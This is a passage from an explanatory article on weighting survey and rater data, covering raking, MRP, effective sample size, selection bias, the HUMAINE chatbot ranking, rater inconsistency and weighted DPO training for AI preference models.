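If the population in the example has a million people, 250,000 of them are young with a degree, and 500 of those became raters. People in this group had a 1 in 500 chance of becoming raters, so each rater from it gets a weight of 500. The other three weights are 750, 500 and 5,000. Dividing all four by 1,000 gives the post-stratification weights. A commenter on *Survey Statistics* points out that estimating probabilities and calibrating by any distance always lead to the same answer when the model treats every cell separately, as it does here. The methods differ only when there are too many cells to treat separately and the analyst has to simplify.

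Propensity weighting is therefore worth considering when an important characteristic is missing from the census but present in a good survey. Suppose people who spend many hours online are more likely both to become raters and to like long responses. A survey that asked about time online could provide the comparison, and the regression could use the number of hours without dividing them into categories. Absent groups and unrecorded characteristics remain problems, and Arletti and colleagues warn that a simple logistic regression can estimate the probabilities badly when characteristics interact.

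### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

MRP starts from the answers instead of the weights. It estimates the preference in every cell with a statistical model, then averages the estimates by population share as in ordinary post-stratification. The difference is that a cell with few raters borrows information from the others. Arletti and colleagues give a simplified formula:

cell estimate = (cell average + δ × overall average) ÷ (1 + δ)

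δ = variance of answers within the cell ÷ (number of raters in the cell × variance between cells)

The fewer raters a cell has, the larger δ is and the further the estimate moves from the cell's own average toward the overall figure. For example, 40% of the older raters without degrees prefer A, and the overall figure is 51.5%. With 100 raters in the cell, δ is about 0.2 and the estimate is 42%. If the cell had five raters, two of whom preferred A, δ would be about 3.8 and the estimate would be 49%.

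A full model also uses the pattern across characteristics. In the example, compared with young raters with degrees, young raters without degrees are 10 points less favorable to A and older raters with degrees are 20 points less favorable. A model that adds these differences would predict 70 − 10 − 20 = 40% for older people without degrees, even if the pool had none. The prediction is right here because the effects of age and education add up. If they did not, there would be no way to detect the error from the data.

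MRP suits pools with many small cells, but it needs the population size of every cell, and Arletti and colleagues note that these counts become hard to obtain as the number of characteristics grows. It also produces an estimate for one question at a time, not a set of weights that a developer can attach to raters and reuse. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the lack of weights. It calculates how much the final estimate would change if one person's answer changed slightly, and uses that sensitivity as the person's weight. These weights are useful for inspecting a model, but they are approximate and change with the question.

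In one example, Giordano and colleagues compare MRP with raking on a survey of 4,364 married women recruited through Twitter. In the raw data, 46% had kept their surnames. The estimate for the US population was 29% with MRP and 26% with raking. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate, was about 1.6 percentage points for MRP and 2.1 for raking. Many of the raking weights were above 30, which appears to explain raking's larger standard error. But raking matched the population more closely on the combination of education and decade of marriage, although neither method was set up to match it. Giordano and colleagues therefore recommend checking such combinations whichever method an analyst uses.

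### How weights reduce precision

Uneven weights make an estimate less precise because they make it depend heavily on a few people. In the raked example, 100 older raters without degrees supply 40% of the weighted answers. If a few of them were unusual, the estimate would change noticeably.

Leslie Kish, an American survey statistician, published the usual measure of this loss in 1965. Let y be 1 if a rater prefers A and 0 otherwise, so that the weighted share is Σwy ÷ Σw. Dorofeev and Grant (2009), in *Appendix E*, derive the formula by assuming that the answers are independent with the same variance σ², and that the weights are fixed. The variance of the weighted share is then

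σ² × Σw² ÷ (Σw)²

An equally weighted sample of m people would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

m = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

The weights for the raked pool sum to 1,000. Their squares sum to about 46 for young raters with degrees, 307 for young raters without, 196 for older raters with degrees and 1,618 for older raters without, for a total of 2,167. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² ÷ 2,167, or about 462. The standard error rises from about 1.5 percentage points to 2.3, and the 95% confidence interval widens from about ±3 points to ±4.6.

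Dividing the actual sample size by the effective one gives 2.17, the factor by which weighting increases the variance. This factor also equals 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For Song and Hong's post-stratified profiles, the factor was 1.002 because their weights were all close to 1.

Different methods pay different prices for the same 51.5%:

| Method | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree | Effective sample size |
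|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Post-stratification | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 359 |
| Raking | 0.30 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 4.02 | 462 |
| Calibration, squared difference | 0.11 | 1.72 | 1.47 | 3.07 | 509 |

Calibration with the squared difference gives the highest effective sample size of any weights that match both margins, because it keeps the weights as equal as the margins allow. But to do this, it counts young people with degrees as 6% of the population, when they are 25%. Post-stratification is the least precise of the three methods, but it is the only one that gives every cell its correct share of the population.

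Weighting is worth the loss of precision only if it removes enough bias. In the example, the weights remove 9.5 points of bias and add less than one point to the standard error, so the weighted estimate is much better. If the groups had almost agreed, weighting would have made the estimate worse. With 1,000 raters and these weights, the unweighted estimate has the smaller expected error whenever its bias is below about 1.7 points. With 10,000 raters in the same proportions, that threshold falls to about 0.6 points, because a larger pool reduces random error but not bias.

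Kish's formula is an approximation. Using the actual variance of the answers within each cell lowers the standard error slightly, from 2.33 to 2.28 points. The gain is larger when the characteristics behind the weights predict the answers well. The formula also accounts only for the weights. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, by Kalton, Brick and Lê, lists other things that affect a survey's precision, including clustering. Preference data are heavily clustered because each rater makes many comparisons. If each of the 1,000 raters made 20, applying the formula to all 20,000 comparisons would give an effective sample size of about 9,200. But a rater who prefers short responses will probably prefer them all 20 times, so the comparisons contain much less information about the population than 9,200 independent ones would.

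### Empty cells

Post-stratification can't give a weight to a cell with no raters, because the formula would divide by zero. Raking can sometimes still produce weights. If the pool had no older raters with degrees, raking would give weighted counts of 350 young people with degrees, 50 young people without and 600 older people without. Both margins would be correct, but the older people without degrees would also represent older graduates.

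Raking fails if the empty cell is older people without degrees. All the older raters then have degrees, so their weights would have to add up to 600 to meet the age target, but the weights of everyone with a degree can add up to only 350. The procedure would keep alternating between the two targets without converging.

The usual remedy is to merge categories. Battaglia and colleagues suggest considering this for any category that makes up less than about 2% of the sample or the population. Merging can bias the estimate, even when no cell is empty. If the developer in the example combined all older raters into one cell, each would get a weight of 2, and the effective sample size would rise from 359 to 696. But older raters with degrees outnumber those without by two to one in the pool, so they would dominate the merged cell, and A's share would be 54.5%, 3 points too high. Developers should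 therefore merge groups that are likely to give similar answers, which may not be the groups next to each other on the form.

### Extreme weights and trimming

Trimming lowers any weight above a chosen limit to that limit, and sometimes raises very low weights as well. It reduces random error but restores some of the bias that the weights removed. If the developer in the example cut the weight of 4.02 to 3, the effective sample size would rise from 462 to 556 and the standard error would fall from 2.3 to 2.1 points. A's share would rise to 52.8%, 1.3 points too high. The typical error, counting both random error and bias, would grow from 2.3 to 2.5 points.

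With only 100 raters in the same proportions, trimming would help because it would reduce the standard error from 7.4 points to 6.7 and add only 1.3 points of bias. A trimming limit that suits a small pilot study may therefore be too strict for a large dataset.

Simple trimming also disturbs the margins, because the trimmed raters no longer represent their full share of the population. Battaglia and colleagues avoid this by trimming during raking, so that the other weights can adjust. Calibration can do the same if the distance G includes a limit on the weights. In the example, a limit of 3 gives weights of 0.10, 1.75, 1.50 and 3.00, which match both margins and still give an estimate of 51.5%. These weights can still cause bias, because they don't match the population's combinations of age and education. Young people with degrees count as only 5% of the population, so if 90% of them preferred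 A, the estimate would be 4 points too low.

If the upper limit on the weights is too low, no solution exists. In the example, older people make up 60% of the population and people with degrees only 35%, so at least 25% of the population must be older people without degrees. The 100 raters in that cell therefore need an average weight of at least 2.5. Sautory reports that INSEE normally keeps the adjustments in its annual business surveys between 0.5 and 2. If no solution exists, it first widens those limits and then merges industries. Song and Hong report that South Korean regulations for election polls require the ratio for each sex, age group and region to lie between 0.7 and 1.5. The pool in the example would fail on age alone, since its older raters have to count double.

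Such a rule forces pollsters to recruit better samples, which is often the cheapest solution for developers too. In the example, adding 100 more young raters with degrees would raise the effective sample size under post-stratification from 359 to about 361, while adding 100 older raters without degrees would raise it to 650.

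## How much bias the weights remove

Survey researchers can test weights by comparing weighted survey answers with official records. In these tests, weighting usually removes less than half of the bias in a self-selected sample. There are no official records of which chatbot response the public prefers, so the survey tests are the best available guide to how much bias rater weights can remove.

### When a weighting variable helps

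If a characteristic divides people into two groups, weighting by it changes an estimate by

(population share − pool share) × (first group's answer − second group's answer)

where both shares are those of the first group. Suppose people who spend many hours online make up 80% of a rater pool but 40% of the population, and 70% of them prefer the longer of two responses, compared with 50% of everyone else. Weighting lowers the share preferring the longer response by 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, from 66% to 58%.

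A weighting variable reduces bias only if it predicts both who takes part and what they answer. If both groups gave the same answers, the weights of 0.5 and 3 would leave the estimate unchanged but halve the effective sample size. If heavy internet users were 40% of the pool as well as of the population, every weight would be 1 and the estimate would stay the same.

Some bias will remain if the people who took part differ from the rest of their own group. When the decision to take part depends on the answer itself, even after accounting for the weighting variables, statisticians call this nonignorable nonresponse. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) points out that conventional weighting does not address it. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris,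 2026) raises the same problem for political surveys that rely on post-stratification or raking.

*Survey Statistics* quotes an example from Bailey about the American National Election Study (ANES), a long-running academic survey. In a year when about 50% of adults voted, 70% of respondents had voted, and weighting reduced this only to about 60%. People interested in politics are probably more willing to answer a political survey, but the researchers could not weight by interest because no official figure exists for how many people are interested. Interest in AI could cause the same problem in preference data.

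The ANES starts from a random sample and pays people to take part, which makes its respondents a much better sample than most rater pools. Even so, Tyler, Hillygus and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are Surveys Struggling to Estimate Vote Shares* that Donald Trump's supporters were less likely than other people to respond to the 2020 study, and less likely to finish it if they did.

### Pew's test of self-selected samples

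Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) used more than 30,000 interviews from June and July 2016 with Americans who had signed up for online surveys. The researchers compared the answers to 24 questions with benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. They repeatedly drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people from the interviews, then weighted each sample in 14 ways, using seven statistical techniques and two sets of variables.

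Before weighting, the estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average, but the error varied widely by question. Estimates of marital status and home ownership were off by less than 2 points, while the samples overstated voting in the 2014 midterm election by 32 points.

Weighting by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region reduced the average bias to about 7.6 points. Adding voter registration, party, ideology and evangelical Christian identity removed another 1.4 points on average. No combination of method and variables brought the average below 6 points, so even the best one removed only about 30% of the original bias.

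The choice of method mattered much less. Besides raking and propensity weighting, the researchers tested matching, which takes a representative target sample and finds the most similar self-selected respondent for each person in it. With both sets of variables, Pew Research Center reports these average biases in percentage points:

| Method | 2,000 interviews | 8,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Raking | 6.3 | 6.3 |
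| Propensity weighting | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Matching | 7.3 | 6.0 |

Matching needs a large pool to find good matches. At its best it beat raking by 0.3 points, and no other technique or combination did better. Quadrupling the number of interviews did not improve raking, because the extra respondents differed from the population in the same unmeasured ways as the first ones.

The political variables helped most on political questions. The average bias on political engagement was 22.3 points without weights, 19.4 with demographic weights and 10.6 with both sets of variables. Voter registration predicts who answers surveys and who votes, so it meets both parts of the condition. Neither set of variables made much difference on questions about family and other personal characteristics.

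Weighting made the estimates of personal finances worse. The respondents were poorer than the public but also better educated. Demographic weights corrected the surplus of graduates by giving more influence to people with less education, who tend to have lower incomes, and this made the sample even poorer. Adding political variables increased the error again, because the weights then also reduced the influence of registered voters, who tend to be better off. A developer who weights raters by education could also increase the error on any question where the pool's less educated members are unlike less educated people in general.

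Some of Pew's questions asked for opinions, which, like preference data, had no benchmark. Adding the political variables to the weighting lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, from 51% to 46%. Other polls suggested that the lower figure was closer to the truth, but the researchers could not be certain. Two developers who choose different but defensible weighting variables could get estimates of the public's preference for a response that differ by several points, with no way to tell which is more accurate.

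### Newer tests

The 2016 interviews are old, and Pew did not test MRP. But Arletti and colleagues describe a 2020 review of similar studies, which also found that weighting sometimes reduced bias but could not be relied on to eliminate it. They conclude that a self-selected sample needs to be large and include many strongly predictive variables.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared six online samples of about 5,000 US adults each, all from the summer of 2021. Three were self-selected, and three came from probability-based panels, which recruit members by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Pew weighted all six the same way and checked them against 28 benchmarks. The average error was 5.8 points for the self-selected samples and 2.6 for the panels. For adults under 30, the errors were 11.2 and 3.6 points.

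Since the weighting was the same, the difference came from who took part and how carefully they answered. But random recruitment was not better on every question. All three randomly recruited panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the self-selected samples were within 1 point.

Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, object to drawing general conclusions from this study. Two of the three self-selected samples came at least partly from marketplaces that pool respondents from many sources, and all three used simple quotas, although better ways of selecting volunteers have existed for decades. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey, but they report a large error in a random sample that one of them commissioned. Just over two weeks before the 2020 US election, its weighted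 results put Joe Biden 20.8 points ahead, more than 16 points above the actual margin.

Enns and Marshall note that only about 2 or 3 in 100 people now respond to typical random-sample surveys, and they recommend judging each survey by how it recruits people and how its past results compare with known facts. They reasonably criticize treating random recruitment as a guarantee, but their argument doesn't make weighting any more effective. They also say that weights cannot solve nonignorable nonresponse in either random or nonrandom samples.

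### An equation for selection bias

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an identity that helps explain why larger samples did not help in Pew's test. Take a population of N people and let G be each person's answer, for example 1 for preferring response A and 0 for preferring response B. Let R be 1 for each of the n people who took part and 0 for everybody else. The sample's average answer equals the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R. The population average of R is n ÷ N, the share of the population that took part, or f. The error is therefore

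average(R × G) ÷ f − average(G) = covariance(R, G) ÷ f

A covariance is the correlation between two quantities, ρ, multiplied by their standard deviations. R can only be 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of the answers gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

The first factor measures how strongly taking part is related to the answer, the second depends on the share of the population in the sample, and the third measures how much people disagree. The identity is exact however people entered the sample, provided the recorded answers are accurate.

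In the earlier example of 1,000 raters from a population of a million, 61% of the pool preferred A, compared with 51.5% of the population. The second factor is √999, or about 31.6, and σ is about 0.5, so an error of 9.5 points corresponds to a correlation of only 0.006. A random sample of 28 people would have the same typical error. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000 for the same unweighted pool because it accounts for random error but not bias.

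Meng's main case is the 2016 US presidential election. He guesses that all the polls in the final weeks together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose that half of the population supports Trump, and that 0.95% of his supporters answer a poll, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The correlation is then about −0.005, which is close to what Meng estimated from the raw data of a large online election survey. The error is

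−0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

so the polls would put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%. A random sample has a typical squared error of σ² ÷ n. Setting this equal to 0.025² gives n = 0.25 ÷ 0.000625 = 400, so the 2.3 million responses are worth about as much as 400 random ones. An analyst who took them for a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.1 points, when the appropriate margin is about 5. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

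The calculation applies to the polls' raw averages and leaves out complications, such as people changing their minds, that would make the polls even less reliable.

Rater pools are a tiny fraction of any national population, which forces ρ to be tiny as well and makes it hard to interpret. An equivalent form of the identity is easier to use. If p is the share of the population that prefers A, then

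error = (participation rate of people who prefer A − rate of people who prefer B) ÷ f × p(1 − p)

In Meng's case, the difference in participation rates is a tenth of the average rate, so the error is 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points, regardless of sample size. A pool of 1,000 raters with this bias is about as accurate as 286 random ones, and a pool of 10,000 is about as accurate as 385. No pool can be more accurate than 400 random raters unless it covers a substantial part of the population.

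Weighting changes the identity in two places. The correlation is now between a person's answer and their weight, with nonparticipants given a weight of 0. The second factor becomes √((1 − f + CV²) ÷ f), where CV again measures how uneven the participants' weights are. With the raked weights from the earlier example, this factor is about 1.47 times as large as without weights, so the weights reduce the error only if they reduce the correlation by more than about a third.

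A developer cannot calculate either correlation from the raters' answers, because the data include only people who took part. Calculating them requires knowing the true answer for the population.

### The 2021 vaccine surveys

COVID-19 vaccinations provided a rare chance to calculate the correlation, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses while several surveys asked people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three weighted online surveys with the CDC's count.

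| Survey | Responses | Weighting variables | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state and other attributes | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Age, sex, state, education, race and ethnicity, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per survey | Age, gender, education, race, region, urban or rural area, income and, in some surveys, party | 4 points |

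In April, Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate of vaccine uptake about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The CDC's count may have been inaccurate, but even if it was off by 5%, the survey would still have overestimated uptake by at least 14 percentage points.

Variables missing from the weights explain part of the error. Adults with no education beyond high school made up 39% of the population but only 21% of Delphi–Facebook's weighted sample, and they were less likely than graduates to be vaccinated. But the Census Bureau weighted by education and race, and its survey still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political views and living in a rural area may account for some of the remaining error. Neither of the large surveys asked about political party, and US census agencies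 are not allowed to.

To compare the effects of weighting and recruitment, Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos survey from March using only age and gender, two of the variables that Delphi–Facebook used. This increased its error by 1 point, to an overestimate of 2 points, while Delphi–Facebook's overestimate at that time was 11 points. Most of the advantage therefore came from how Ipsos found its respondents. It recruited them by mail from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those without internet at home. Only 21 people in the March survey were in this offline group, but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point.

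Small surveys can also be wrong. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure. A biased survey can also mismeasure change. The errors of the two large surveys grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 in May, so both exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading. A developer who asks the same skewed pool about a chatbot every month could misjudge how opinions are changing in the same way.

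Developers could run a rough version of the vaccine test on their own raters by asking a few questions that official surveys also ask, leaving the answers out of the weights, and comparing the weighted results with the official figures. A large gap would show that the pool was still skewed, but a small gap would be less informative because samples can be accurate about marital status and badly wrong about voting, as Pew's were.

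### HUMAINE's weighted ranking of chatbots

Petrova and colleagues applied these methods to AI in a human preference study that appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their framework, HUMAINE, ranks chatbots by a weighted vote. Participants chose their own topic, had at least three exchanges with a pair of chatbots, and then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities. They made 119,890 judgments in total.

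Petrova and colleagues analyzed the votes with a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests with ties into ratings. Each chatbot has a skill, plus an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group that records how much better or worse it does with that group. For a given rater, the advantage a of one chatbot over another is

a = difference in skill + difference in adjustments ÷ √3

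where a chatbot's adjustments for the rater's three groups are added together. The division by √3 keeps the combined effect of the three characteristics on the same scale as one. The probabilities of the three outcomes are

win = e^a ÷ Z, tie = v ÷ Z, loss = e^(−a) ÷ Z, with Z = e^a + e^(−a) + v

The number v controls how common ties are and differs for each quality. With v = 0.22, equal chatbots tie 10% of the time, about the rate HUMAINE found for the overall winner. A chatbot with an advantage of 0.2 would then win 54% of its contests, tie 10% and lose 36%. On trust, ethics and safety, where 65% of votes were ties, v would be about 3.7, and a chatbot with the same advantage would win 21% of its contests and lose 14%.

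The model is hierarchical, so it shrinks the groups' adjustments toward zero when the data give little reason to think that groups differ, much as MRP does. It then weights the adjustments by each group's share of the population:

population skill = skill + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average political adjustment) ÷ √3

This calculation needs only the margins, because the model assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics are additive, with no extra effect for combinations such as being young and conservative. The paper describes all the population shares as census data, but the US census does not ask about politics, so the political shares must have come from another source.

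Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from each group, and before weighting, the model counts the groups within each characteristic equally. Weighting replaces these equal shares with their real shares of the population. The effect is probably small for age, because the three age groups are broadly similar in size in the US and UK, and larger for ethnicity, because most people in both countries are white.

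The formula averages skills rather than votes, so it can favor a chatbot that would lose most contests. Suppose one chatbot has an advantage of 2 over another among 40% of the population and a disadvantage of 1 among the other 60%. Its average advantage is 0.2, so without ties the formula predicts it would win 60% of contests. But it would win 98% of contests in the first group and 12% in the second, or 46% overall. Real demographic groups probably differ too little for this to happen often, but it could matter for a chatbot that people either love or hate.

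Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age divided preferences most, and it also affected how often people declared a tie. Participants aged 55 and over declared a tie for overall winner in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% among those under 35. On reasoning and task performance, the older group declared ties in 39% of comparisons and the younger group in 32%. Since age affects both people's preferences and who signs up for paid online studies, it is probably a useful weighting variable. Gender and education might be too, but the statistical model did not include them.

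These results can't show how much bias the weights removed, because there is no known ranking of the chatbots by the general public to compare them with. All the participants came from Prolific, and using the weights means assuming that the young adults who join Prolific have the same tastes as those who don't.

### Weak predictors and changing ranks

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, published in June 2026 when the study had grown to 51 models, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people reach and describe their decisions. That figure doesn't directly measure which chatbot people choose, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about age. Prolific sorted the votes into styles, such as preferring one chatbot on nearly every quality or choosing a winner despite judging it worse on at least one. The mix of styles was nearly the same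 in every demographic group. Demographics also explained about 1% of the variation in how much people wrote in optional comments.

In the same report, DeepSeek's models and the best Qwen model, which Prolific considers strong on substance, ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK. Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models, which Prolific considers strong on style, ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

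Both findings can be true because predicting one person's choice is much harder than detecting a difference between two large groups. Suppose 55% of Americans and 45% of Britons prefer chatbot A to chatbot B. With equal numbers from each country, the variance of individual choices is 0.25, and the variance between the countries' averages is 0.05² = 0.0025. Country therefore explains 1% of the variation. A guess based on a person's country would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But A would win by 10 points in the US and lose by 10 in the UK, and a few thousand votes would be enough to show this.

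Ranks make such differences look larger. Many chatbots in the middle of the table are almost equally popular, so a change of a percentage point or two in a chatbot's share of wins can move it past several others.

Weighting is useful for the same reason. If 90% of the raters in this example were American but the target population was half American and half British, 54% of the raters would prefer A, even though the population was evenly split. Weighting by country would correct this 4-point error, but it would not help predict what any particular person wanted.

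The report's results are less encouraging for differences that demographics don't capture. For the most frequently compared pairs of chatbots, the share of wins varied by 25 to 40 percentage points depending on the voters' style of judgment. People repeated their style in later comparisons at 2.7 times the rate expected by chance. If people who join Prolific have a different mix of styles from the public, demographic weights will not correct for the difference. Nobody has population figures for judgment styles, and Prolific works out each style from the vote itself, so styles can't be used to balance a pool of voters in advance.

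A more reassuring possibility is that people mostly agree about which response is better, so an unrepresentative pool does little harm. Prolific could predict the winner from the conversation about 66% of the time, and adding information about the rater barely improved the predictions. But the unpredictable third of votes could reflect tastes that Prolific has not measured, or people who would choose differently if asked again. Prolific plans to have the same people repeat the same comparisons, which would help distinguish these explanations, but had not done so by June.

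Prolific sells rater recruitment, so it has a commercial interest in persuading developers that representative samples matter and that they should pay to learn more about raters than their demographics. Its arithmetic is sound, but independent researchers should check the size of the effects using people recruited elsewhere.

### Answers that weighting cannot repair

Weighting changes how much each answer counts but assumes the answer is correct. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that the usual methods for making self-selected samples representative all depend on this assumption.

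Some people answer survey questions without reading them. In the 2021 self-selected samples that Pew Research Center studied, 8% of respondents answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability-based panels. The rate was 15% among respondents under 30 and 19% among Hispanic respondents. If a rater pool had too few people from these groups, weighting would give their careless answers more influence.

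Other people answer in good faith but give a different answer the next time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such changes in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, in which a chatbot returned a greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

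Ghafouri and colleagues sort unstable answers into several types. Some people have no opinion but answer because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever they happen to notice. For example, somebody may rate a neutral answer about a celebrity highly for its balance one day and mark it down as evasive the next. Of 44 cases in PRISM where a person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. These classifications required judgment, and other researchers might have divided the cases differently.

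To measure the effect on harm labels, the researchers calculated an inconsistency score for each PluriHarms rater. The score compares how much a person's ratings vary within one subject, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests. The more consistent half of the raters rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points out of 100 on average. When the researchers removed the inconsistent raters and took majority votes from small groups, 18.6% of requests switched between harmful and not harmful.

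This figure probably overstates the effect of inconsistency. In simulations with groups of five raters, the verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted, but also for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The vote on some requests is close, so almost any change in who votes can reverse the verdict. The score is also imperfect, because a person may have good reasons for rating two requests about privacy very differently. The 13-point difference is harder to attribute to chance, and it means removing inconsistent raters would make a harm filter stricter.

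A developer can't use demographic weights to identify these raters, because age, education, income, ethnicity, politics and several psychological measures explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency among the 97 people in the analysis. The developer would have to measure consistency directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

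The developer could then exclude the least consistent raters or multiply each person's population weight by a consistency score. Either step would change the balance of the groups somewhat, so the developer would need to adjust the weights to the margins again. Ghafouri and colleagues say whether this would produce a better reward model is still an open question.

Repeated items would not reveal raters who consistently answer a different question from the one the developer intended. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean kind. If older and younger raters tend to read the word differently, weighting by age would correct the share of each group but still average two different measurements. Asking about accuracy and kindness separately would work better.

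## Training on weighted human judgments

After assigning each rater a weight, the developer has to use the weights in training. In a simulation, duplicating the labels of under-represented raters corrected a model's predictions where the labels were common enough. In the fullest test with real raters, weighting produced a small gain and training on a selected panel produced a larger one, but the test's design allows several explanations for both gains.

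### Copying, resampling and multiplying the loss

The most direct method is to copy each rater's comparisons in proportion to the rater's weight. The raked weights in the earlier example were 0.30, 1.24, 0.99 and 4.02. Rounding them to whole numbers would leave 0, 1, 1 and 4 copies and delete the 500 young raters with degrees, half of the pool. But only the ratios between weights matter, so the developer can multiply them all by 3.3 before rounding, which gives 1, 4, 3 and 13 copies. Each cell's share is then within about a percentage point of its raked share. The dataset becomes more than three times as large, and each epoch (one pass of training over the data) takes proportionally longer.

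Resampling keeps the dataset at its original size. The developer draws raters at random with replacement, giving each a chance proportional to their weight. This avoids rounding fractional weights but leaves some raters' data unused. In 1,000 draws, a rater with a weight of 0.30 has a 74% chance of never appearing, compared with 2% for a rater with a weight of 4.02. Drawing a new sample for every epoch brings in some of the raters left out of the first.

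The third method multiplies each comparison's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, by that comparison's weight. Machine learning researchers call this importance weighting. It keeps one copy of every comparison and uses the exact weights.

On average, all three methods push the model in the same direction. They differ in practice because training adjusts the model after each small batch of examples. A comparison that counts 13 times as much as the others in its batch can dominate that batch, whereas 13 copies would be spread over many batches. Developers can steady the adjustments by dividing each batch's weighted loss by the sum of its weights, but this weakens the weighting when batches are small, and in a batch of one the weight cancels out.

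### The weighted DPO loss

For one comparison, with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, DPO calculates

u = β × [log(π(y⁺) ÷ π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) ÷ π_ref(y⁻))]

ℓ = −log σ(u), with σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u))

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from that copy. σ(u) is in effect the model's estimate of the probability that the rater would choose y⁺.

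At the start, the two models are identical, so u is 0, σ(u) is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen response ten times as probable and the rejected response half as probable, u rises to 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30. σ(u) is then 57% and the loss is 0.55.

Ordinary DPO averages ℓ over all comparisons, which favors prolific raters. The weighted loss first averages within each rater:

L = Σ w_i × L_i ÷ Σ w_i, where L_i = (sum of ℓ over rater i's comparisons) ÷ N_i

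Each comparison by rater i counts w_i ÷ N_i, where w_i is the rater's weight and N_i is the number of comparisons the rater made. Suppose an older rater without a degree (weight 4.02) makes 10 comparisons and a young graduate (weight 0.30) makes 100. Each of the older rater's comparisons counts 0.402, and each of the graduate's counts 0.003. In total, the older rater has 13.4 times the graduate's influence, which matches the ratio of their weights. Without the division by N_i, the older rater would have only 1.34 times the graduate's influence.

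The division also places a rater's whole weight on a single comparison if they made only one, which further lowers the effective sample size. A developer can limit this by asking each rater for a minimum number of comparisons. The same multipliers work for RLHF, because the reward model's loss on each comparison is usually −log σ of the difference between the two responses' scores.

### PAIR and simulated raters

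Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the copying method, called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. The team included all three people who wrote the 2024 position paper that proposed borrowing weights from surveys.

The researchers took 3,000 tweets that real people had labeled for offensive language and hate speech, and kept 12 labels of each kind per tweet. They simulated a population split evenly between type A people, who are less likely to object to a tweet than the real raters, and type B people, who are more likely to. If 60% of the real raters found a tweet offensive and the shift was 20 percentage points, each simulated type A rater had a 40% chance of labeling it offensive and each type B rater an 80% chance. The shifts ranged from 5 to 30 points.

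| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected | 6 | 3, each used twice |

In the skewed set, the weights are 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the researchers copied every type B label once.

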